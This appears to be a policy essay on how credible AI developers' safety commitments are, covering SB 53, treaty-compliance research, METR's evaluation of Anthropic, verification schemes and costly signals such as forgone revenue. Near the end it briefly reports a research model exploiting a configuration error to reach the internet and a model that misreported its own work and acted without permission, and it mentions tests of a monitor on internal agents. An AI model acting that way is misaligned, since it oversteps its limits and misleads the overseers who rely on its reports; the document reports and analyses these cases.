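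Meta had joined the 2023 White House pledges and the Seoul commitments, and it later signed the September 2026 accord. None of these carries a legal penalty. Signing them but refusing the code fits a company that promises freely when nobody can enforce the promise, but it also fits one that takes legal obligations seriously and will not accept terms it considers unclear. Meta had released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, which may have made some of the code's safety measures harder for it to apply than for its rivals. The refusal is decent evidence that Meta expected the code to be burdensome, but the burden could have come from careless practices, its way of releasing models or the way the code was drafted.

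### Do companies respond by promising less?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write easier rules. A company that promises "at least four weeks of testing" can violate SB 53 by stopping after three, while one that promises "appropriate testing" probably cannot. Consumer law creates the same incentive, since California's deception claim against OpenAI depends on the assurances the company gave.

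The fine alone is too small to explain much of a retreat from specific promises. If such a promise carries a 5% risk of accidental breach, the expected fine is at most $50,000. Lawyers may worry more about the investigation, the publicity and the private lawsuits that could follow an official finding.

Zhu found that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This is consistent with companies promising less, but does not show that law caused them to. Anthropic softened its pause commitment in October 2024, nearly a year before SB 53 became law. A better test would compare the rate of weakening before and after the law for covered and uncovered companies, but this would be difficult because nearly every company with a framework operates in California.

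Companies can also divide their promises between documents. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. If SB 53's duty to comply applies only to the first, Anthropic can put more ambitious goals in the second without risking a fine for missing them. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still covers both. Separating the documents may encourage companies to set more ambitious goals, but readers may wrongly assume that the law enforces every safety promise.

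Changes to the compliance document are also harder to track. Zhu found that it had gone through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosts it. Readers can see Anthropic's list of changes but cannot check it against the earlier versions.

### What treaty researchers found

The international law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally keep their treaties and that most breaches come from ambiguous wording or limited capacity to comply. They concluded that help and persuasion usually matter more than punishment.

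Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states may comply with their treaties because the treaties require little. They call an agreement deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Using a model of trade and examples from arms control, trade and the environment, they argued that deeper agreements create larger gains from cheating and so need stronger penalties. If a developer already tests its models for four weeks, it will keep a promise to test for four weeks without the threat of a fine, but it might need that threat to keep a promise to test for eight.

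Their argument makes a high compliance rate ambiguous, but it does not prove that any particular treaty is shallow. Proving that requires knowing what states would have done without the treaty. Supporters of the Chayes view can also reply that shallow agreements may deepen as the parties learn to trust each other.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, tried to measure the effect of accepting Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, which forbids members that accept it to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. Simmons compared more than 100 countries over about three decades and found that those that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, after accounting for economic conditions. She attributed this mainly to reputation, since breaking a legal commitment might frighten investors.

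*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) re-examined the IMF case with a statistical model that tried to account for possible differences between governments that signed and those that did not that were missing from the data, such as a private determination to keep markets open. In this model, the commitment appeared to have little effect of its own, and most of the apparent constraint came from which governments chose to sign.

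Simmons and Hopkins (2005) responded in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both attract countries that already intend to comply and change how its signers behave. They objected that von Stein's result depended on strong statistical assumptions, and they compared signers with non-signers that had similar measured characteristics. This produced an effect close to Simmons's original estimate. However, matching on measured characteristics does not remove differences in private intentions, which were von Stein's concern. The size of the effect remains uncertain even with data on more than 100 countries, and fewer than 20 companies have published AI safety frameworks.

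In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) examined 166 countries over nearly 40 years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties often had better records than those that had not. But after she accounted for other differences between countries, ratification was not reliably associated with better conduct, and was sometimes associated with worse. She suggested that where monitoring is weak, a government can win praise by ratifying and escape pressure to change. Chemical companies may have used Responsible Care similarly.

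Goodman and Jinks (2003), in *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties*, objected that ratification may expose abuses that previously went unrecorded, which would make a country look worse as it became more open. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time*, found support for a related concern, that monitors had applied stricter standards over time. After he corrected for this, ratifying the convention against torture was associated with better conduct.

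California's incident reports could mislead readers in the same way. From January 2027, the state must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. A rise from 5 incidents to 20 could mean that models were more dangerous or that companies were more willing to report. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers will not know which companies reported the incidents.

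## Outside checking: can a broken promise be seen?

A penalty deters a company only if the people who would impose it learn of the breach. The company in the earlier example would gain $50 million by releasing a model early and lose $100 million if caught. If a legislature raised the penalty tenfold, to $1 billion, but only one breach in 50 was detected, the expected penalty would be $20 million and the company would still break its promise. With the original penalty, a chance of detection above 50% would be enough to deter it.

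For a breach to have consequences, someone has to examine the right part of the company, recognise the breach and tell whoever can punish it. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 70% and 90%, the chance of all three is about 50%, just enough to deter this company. If the company can keep most findings private and the chance of the third step falls to 20%, the overall chance falls to 11%, even though the inspectors see as much as before.

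Agreeing to an inspection can also be a costly signal. Suppose hosting inspectors costs any company $2 million in staff time, plus $100 million if the inspectors publish evidence of serious carelessness. A careful company that puts the chance of that at 5% expects to pay $7 million, while a careless one that puts it at 60% expects to pay $62 million. If inspection earns trust worth $20 million, only the careful company agrees.

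That difference shrinks if companies can remove damaging findings. If removal cuts the careless company's chance of exposure to 10%, its expected cost is $12 million, so it agrees to the inspection too. Outsiders then cannot tell which of the two inspected companies is careful.

### Who checks, and who may publish

| Kind of check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker sees | Who decides what the public learns |
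|---|---|---|---|
| Published self-report | Nobody; the company checks itself | Everything, in principle | The company |
| Invited evaluator | The company | What the company agrees to show | The evaluator, often after the company removes confidential material |
| Paid auditor | Usually the company | What the contract covers | Usually the company |
| Inspector with legal powers | A government or treaty body | What the law entitles it to demand | The authority, within secrecy rules |

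An auditor has a reason to please a client who pays the bill. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom factories chose and paid systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. For some factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The auditors that the signers of the September 2026 accord are due to hire by the end of December will work under terms closer to those of the auditors whom factories chose and paid.

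Inspectors with legal powers may tell the public very little. American bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, but they can deter misconduct without publicity because they can order a bank to change its conduct. The AI Act gives the European Commission some similar powers over AI developers, such as demanding documents and evaluating models itself. An invited evaluator cannot order a developer to do anything, so its influence depends heavily on what it may publish.

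### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed example of an invited evaluation is the non-profit METR's work at Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company said that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate, and that METR would publish its results.

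The assessment had begun in August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

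METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed. The table shows how much the figure depends on the method.

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
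| Anthropic's index of many benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators write that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate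 other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

### What the August report had left out

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. It gave a central estimate of just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

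A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public sentence was consistent with that indicator. But it would have given readers the wrong impression, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR found that the report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

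The number 2 mattered because Anthropic's policy uses it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets its threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

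Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Five days after METR published its report, Anthropic told them it had met the threshold. The report may have prompted the change, but Anthropic cited its own expectations, so the timing is only weak evidence that outside checking made the company more candid.

METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May, finding that the same section of its February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic then gave METR deeper access, which a company that wanted only praise would have been less likely to do.

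### Reading access and redaction together

If a company can prove something good about itself and stays silent, observers may reasonably assume the worst. That reasoning is much weaker when a company with nothing embarrassing to hide would also stay silent. Suppose 90% of companies with nothing to hide would withhold details of how they train their models, as would 95% of companies with something to hide. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a company had nothing to hide would lower it only to about 49% after seeing the company withhold those details.

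An earlier METR project supports Anthropic's explanation. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk of AI agents acting without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Anthropic was therefore more willing to share evidence about dangerous agents than about the speed of its research, as one would expect if it mainly feared helping competitors.

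METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so Anthropic could not present a heavily redacted report as complete. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question more than METR says is ideal.

Anthropic may also have lost little by letting METR publish this finding. The report came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors may have welcomed it. Allowing METR to publish evidence of neglected safeguards would have been a stronger signal.

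METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Outsiders lacked this kind of figure when OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to one safety team. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, so it was not suppressing a finding. But Anthropic already knew the split and could guess what METR would find, so it may have wanted to avoid a result less welcome than the rest of the assessment. It may also have wanted to keep the split confidential, since rivals could learn something about its training plans from it.

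In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Legislators could then examine the evidence without necessarily passing it to Anthropic's competitors, which would remove most of the stated reason for withholding it.

### Is an invited evaluator independent?

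Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that if METR were held to the rules for accountants, conflicts of interest would probably force it to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

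The November reports answer only part of Gyges's September criticism. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic, which a captured evaluator would have avoided. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But the objection about authority still holds, because when Anthropic removed evidence and cancelled a check, METR could only report it. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

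### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October and linked them to the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

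OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep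 its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

OpenAI has not published enough detail to show whether confidentiality was the real reason for the dismissal or a pretext used by a company that resents outside checking. Even a company that values such checking might dismiss someone who shared secrets carelessly. OpenAI had also let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, test the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and they published the weaknesses they found, so the company was not refusing all scrutiny.

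Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make checking less effective. Suppose an evaluator interviews ten employees who know about a problem, and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it. The evaluator then has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If nervousness cuts each employee's chance to 5%, the evaluator's falls to 40%. The researchers said they feared this kind of change among their former colleagues. OpenAI could limit it by telling staff exactly what they may share with an evaluator.

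### Offers that depend on verification

Outside checking also matters for promises to slow down if rivals do. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause development if other developers verifiably did the same. A petition in July also concerned a slowdown conditional on others' verified conduct. In September, Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading developer give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. In the passage, which Gyges quotes, he calls this the key step in making commitments about the pace of development verifiable. He committed Anthropic to taking that step unilaterally.

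Verification would answer Aumann's objection that even a developer set on racing gains by offering to slow down. If the rival slows only after confirming that the developer has slowed, the developer gains nothing from a false offer.

Until verification exists, though, the offer is cheap. Suppose it earns a developer goodwill worth $20 million, and an insincere developer would lose $300 million if it had to slow down. If there is a 2% chance that rivals slow down and someone can verify it, the offer costs the insincere developer $6 million on average, so it makes the offer too. At 10%, the expected cost is $30 million, so it doesn't make the offer. The offer therefore becomes better evidence of sincerity as verification becomes more likely, and withdrawing it at that point would be some evidence of insincerity.

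Anthropic's wording in June makes its offer weaker still. Saying that it expects to slow down is a forecast, and if the company later carried on, it could say it had misjudged its situation. Letting METR in was a better signal because it required an immediate sacrifice and exposed the company to criticism. But that let outsiders check Anthropic, whereas Anthropic's condition for slowing down requires someone to check its rivals.

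The pace of development is also hard to measure, even from the inside. METR's central estimate was that the pace had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. If a company promised to cut its pace by a quarter, from 2 times the old rate to 1.5, evaluators with the same access as METR could easily fail to tell whether it had. They could more easily check whether the company had stopped a particular training run or held back a named model.

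### A lawsuit over the talk itself

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that they accuse the companies' leaders of making an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. The lawsuit could make talking about a slowdown more expensive, because American antitrust law allows successful plaintiffs to recover three times their losses. But the subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements are not usually enough by themselves.

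If a sincere company and an insincere one run the same legal risk by speaking, the risk works like the flat fee described earlier. It turns cheap talk into a costly signal only if the sincere company values a joint slowdown enough to speak anyway and the insincere one doesn't think the goodwill is worth a lawsuit. The risk could also silence both, or give a company that never wanted to slow down a respectable reason for saying nothing.

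Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Neither position is much evidence of sincerity. A company that wants a deal would ask for legal protection, but a company that wants a reason to wait might ask for it too. Altman's statement would be stronger evidence if OpenAI accepted a specific check on its conduct without a waiver.

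### What states could verify about one another

An agreement between states would need checks that work even when the parties distrust each other. Most proposals focus on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods. Some, such as satellite imaging and customs data analysis, need little cooperation from the state under suspicion. Others require on-site inspectors or changes to the chips.

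*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how checks on training could work. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of each training run. Inspectors could later test whether the records explained the snapshots, ideally without learning the developer's secrets. States would also have to track where advanced chips went, so that inspectors knew which chips to examine.

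| What a rival state wants to know | How well it could check |
|---|---|
| Whether a very large data centre exists | Fairly well from outside, using satellite images and energy data |
| How many advanced chips a country has | Roughly from trade records, better with access to chip factories |
| What a known data centre is computing | Poorly from outside; inspectors would need reliable records or monitoring devices |
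| Whether any undeclared site exists | Never with certainty, though several independent sources can raise confidence |
| How quickly researchers are finding better methods | Hardly at all by monitoring hardware |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are cautiously optimistic about verifying large-scale AI development. They identify six largely independent approaches, three based on chips or devices attached to them and three on people, including whistleblower programmes. If one approach failed, another might still detect a violation. But many of the devices have not yet been built or thoroughly tested, so states could not rely on the full system soon.

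Even a good monitoring system would sometimes flag countries that are complying. Suppose states carry out 200 checks, 20 of them on countries that are cheating. If monitoring catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it raises 18 correct alarms and 9 false ones. A third of the alarms are false, so a state that retaliated after every alarm would often punish a country that had kept its promise. States would need a way to investigate an alarm before acting on it, which usually means giving inspectors more access.

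A treaty that tracked only computing power would probably also have missed the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, because faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Inspectors would have needed evidence such as the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted to keep them from competitors. A government would probably be at least as reluctant to show such evidence to a rival state.

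## Giving up revenue or market position

Outsiders need a company's cooperation to check most safety promises, but they can often see for themselves that it has turned down a customer or held back a product. Such signals are also hard to fake, as *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* uses the term, because a company cannot show restraint by withholding a model without actually withholding it.

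Forgone revenue may be the strongest signal of all, but the loss has to be real, visible and voluntary to count. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, but it had no product to sell, so it gave up almost no revenue.

Spence's condition also requires the loss to be larger for a company that does not care about safety. Suppose holding back a model for ten weeks costs a developer $40 million in profit and earns it $25 million in goodwill. A developer that doesn't care about safety would lose $15 million by waiting, so it releases the model. A developer that would pay $50 million to avoid the harm an early release might do is $35 million better off holding back. If the public rewarded restraint so generously that the goodwill was worth $60 million, both would hold back, and observers couldn't tell which one cared about safety.

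### Estimating the loss

A rough estimate takes three steps:

1. Work out what the company would have sold, leaving out sales that would only have replaced those of its older products, and subtract the cost of serving the new customers.
2. Multiply by the time the company held back, and subtract what it later earned from customers who waited.
3. Subtract what it gained in return, such as publicity, easier hiring, goodwill from officials or a lower risk of lawsuits.

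In the example, the new model might have brought in $20 million a week, half of it from customers switching from an older model. If computing for the other half cost $4 million, the developer would have lost $6 million a week in profit, or $60 million over ten weeks. Customers who waited might later have brought back $20 million of that, leaving the $40 million loss. Subtracting $25 million in goodwill reduces the sacrifice to $15 million, on $200 million of delayed sales.

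The estimate should be based on what the company expected when it made the choice. A lost lead over competitors may matter more than the lost sales, but it is much harder to estimate in money.

### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, about three and a half months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* treats the delay as a costly signal. It argues that Anthropic gave up possible revenue to avoid the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off, and that this made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

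Anthropic probably did not expect to lose much by delaying Claude's release. ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users in two months, but that success surprised even OpenAI. Anthropic was also less than two years old when ChatGPT appeared and had never sold a product, so it might have released Claude late even without safety concerns.

Publicity is a poor explanation for the original decision, because few outsiders knew that Claude existed. For the same reason, outsiders must rely largely on Anthropic's own later account of its motives. Google also held back a chatbot in the same period, partly for commercial reasons. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because of the risk to its reputation.

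According to CSET, Anthropic waited only until another company released a similarly capable product. The delay is therefore evidence that Anthropic did not want to go first, but much weaker evidence of whether it would hold back after a rival's release.

CSET's judgement became part of a dispute at OpenAI because Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board. Orland (2023) reported that the paper contrasted OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision not to turn its technology into a product. According to Futurism, which cites an email seen by The New York Times, Sam Altman reprimanded Toner and told her the paper put OpenAI at risk during a federal investigation. He wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

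According to a New Yorker account relayed in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Altman then set board members against one another in an attempt to remove Toner. She and other directors dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days.

Altman's reaction suggests that a reputation for caution had commercial value, since he thought an unfavourable comparison in a policy paper could damage OpenAI. Anthropic may have gained from the same comparison, which would reduce its net sacrifice. Toner's position makes the paper's praise more believable than Anthropic's own account, because she was criticising a company she helped govern.

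### Sales to Chinese-controlled companies

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other regions it does not serve. Its terms already excluded customers inside those regions, but some had gained access through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). OpenAI had blocked access from China the year before, but the ownership test was new. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described it as the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company.

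TRT World put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic had reported annualised revenue of just over $5 billion in August, so a loss of $300 million a year would have been about 6%. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive had discussed the effect on revenue with the Financial Times. A company has reason to make its sacrifices sound large. The real loss would be smaller if some Chinese-owned firms found another way to get access, or if Anthropic used the freed computing capacity to serve other customers.

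Anthropic's stated reason was that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. This fits Amodei's earlier position. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that he had publicly called for technology sanctions on China. But Anthropic also had a commercial motive. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was concerned such companies could use its models to speed up their own AI development through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among other firms.

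Legal risk is a weaker explanation. Anthropic warned in its 2026 share-offering filing that future American rules might stop it from serving customers linked to China (Zhou 2026, *The China Clause*). A company that already expected such rules in 2025 would have expected to give up only the sales it could make before they arrived. But it could also have kept that revenue by waiting for the rules.

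The restriction is fairly good evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue to keep its technology away from the Chinese state. It is poor evidence of how carefully the company tests its models, because a developer can be hawkish about China and still be careless about safety.

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describing the model's abilities and risks. It did not intend to release the model to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that Anthropic had concluded the model was too good at hacking for a broad release. Selected organisations received access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

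Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the end of May. The table uses a rough average of $40 billion in annualised revenue for the nine weeks and shows how much revenue Anthropic gave up under three assumptions, before subtracting computing costs.

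| Extra sales a general release would have brought | Revenue given up over nine weeks |
|---|---|
| 2% | $140 million |
| 10% | $690 million |
| 20% | $1.4 billion |

Which row is right depends mainly on how much spare computing capacity Anthropic had. Demand was already straining its supply that spring, and it was buying capacity from Amazon, Google and others. If it had none to spare, a general release would mostly have taken capacity from other paying customers, and the first row is closest.

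Capacity explains the choice of customers less well. A company short of chips would probably ration a model by price. In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in sectors including power, water and healthcare, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). A company that wanted to protect against hackers would choose such organisations, although many would also make valuable long-term customers.

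Another possibility is that Anthropic exaggerated the danger for publicity. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. So Anthropic did not invent the danger, but publicity could still have been part of the motive, since saying publicly that a model is too powerful to sell also advertises the company that built it.

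Even a careless developer might have hesitated to sell a powerful hacking tool to everyone, because victims could sue and the government could intervene, so a delay of a few weeks is weaker evidence that a developer is careful. Anthropic expected that many other companies might have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. On that estimate, it held back for between a sixth and a third of its lead, which is a substantial sacrifice if the lead was valuable and Anthropic had the capacity to exploit it.

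### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to drop its conditions or lose a $200 million contract. He also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually kept for companies, such as Huawei, from hostile states. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

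The refusal meets the conditions better than the earlier cases. The contract had a known value, the threat was public, and Anthropic could have avoided the loss by agreeing. Limited capacity does not explain the refusal, because the dispute was over how the Pentagon could use the model. Legal caution does not explain it either, because it would have favored accepting the terms. Doubts about Claude's reliability might explain a reluctance to let it control weapons, since it could kill the wrong people, but they do not explain the objection to surveillance.

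The appeal to staff and customers is harder to rule out as a motive for the refusal. The contract was worth about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, and the company might have lost more if researchers had resigned over military work. Its revenue more than tripled in the following months, so any loss of customers was too small to show in the total. The refusal may still have cost Anthropic money, because revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute.

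Two courts have since ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. On 27 August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

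Since the appeals ruling, other developers know that insisting on limits can lead to a designation that survives in court. A company that refused the Pentagon's terms today would therefore send a stronger signal than Anthropic did in February. Accepting them would be weaker evidence of indifference to such limits, since even a company that disliked the terms might decide it could not afford to lose the revenue.

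### Costs that others impose

A loss is evidence about a company only to the extent that the company could have avoided it. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company would have lost sales whether or not it cared about safety. Fortune (2026) counted this as the second time the government had blacklisted Anthropic, but the first was a different kind of evidence because Anthropic refused in February knowing that refusal could lead to a designation.

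An imposed cost is evidence of a company's priorities only to the extent that the company expected it. Suppose Anthropic was certain to lose the $200 million contract if it refused, and saw a 30% chance of a designation that would cost it another $2 billion. By refusing, it accepted an expected loss of $800 million. If the designation then cost $5 billion, the extra $3 billion would reflect bad luck or the government's anger, and observers would learn nothing more from it about Anthropic's priorities.

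*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic later told investors its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The warning shows that the company recognised the risk by October, but not how much it had expected in February to lose. Companies selling shares also list almost every conceivable risk to avoid lawsuits.

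### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI's clearest sacrifices came in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's own safety framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

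Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new security measures had brought "great cost and delays", and monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

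OpenAI's pause in frontier model training is a rare case of a company acting on a written promise to slow down when doing so was expensive. OpenAI's revenue had grown from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some OpenAI investors were disappointed. The figures come from *“Slamming on the Brakes”, OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI could have invoked its clause about competitors or rewritten the framework, but it did neither in August.

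But the pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Even a company that cared about little except money would fear a second incident, and the lawsuits and government action that might follow, if its models had just broken into another firm's systems. The pause would have been much better evidence of caution if it had come a month before the attack.

Some commenters quoted by Liu suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot easily test either idea, because they can see that a product is missing from the market but not that a training run has stopped. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so any lost sales would not come until later.

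OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

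OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without permission. The explanation that the product was not ready is therefore partly true. Customers do not want a model that misreports its own work, so a company concerned only with sales might also have held it back.

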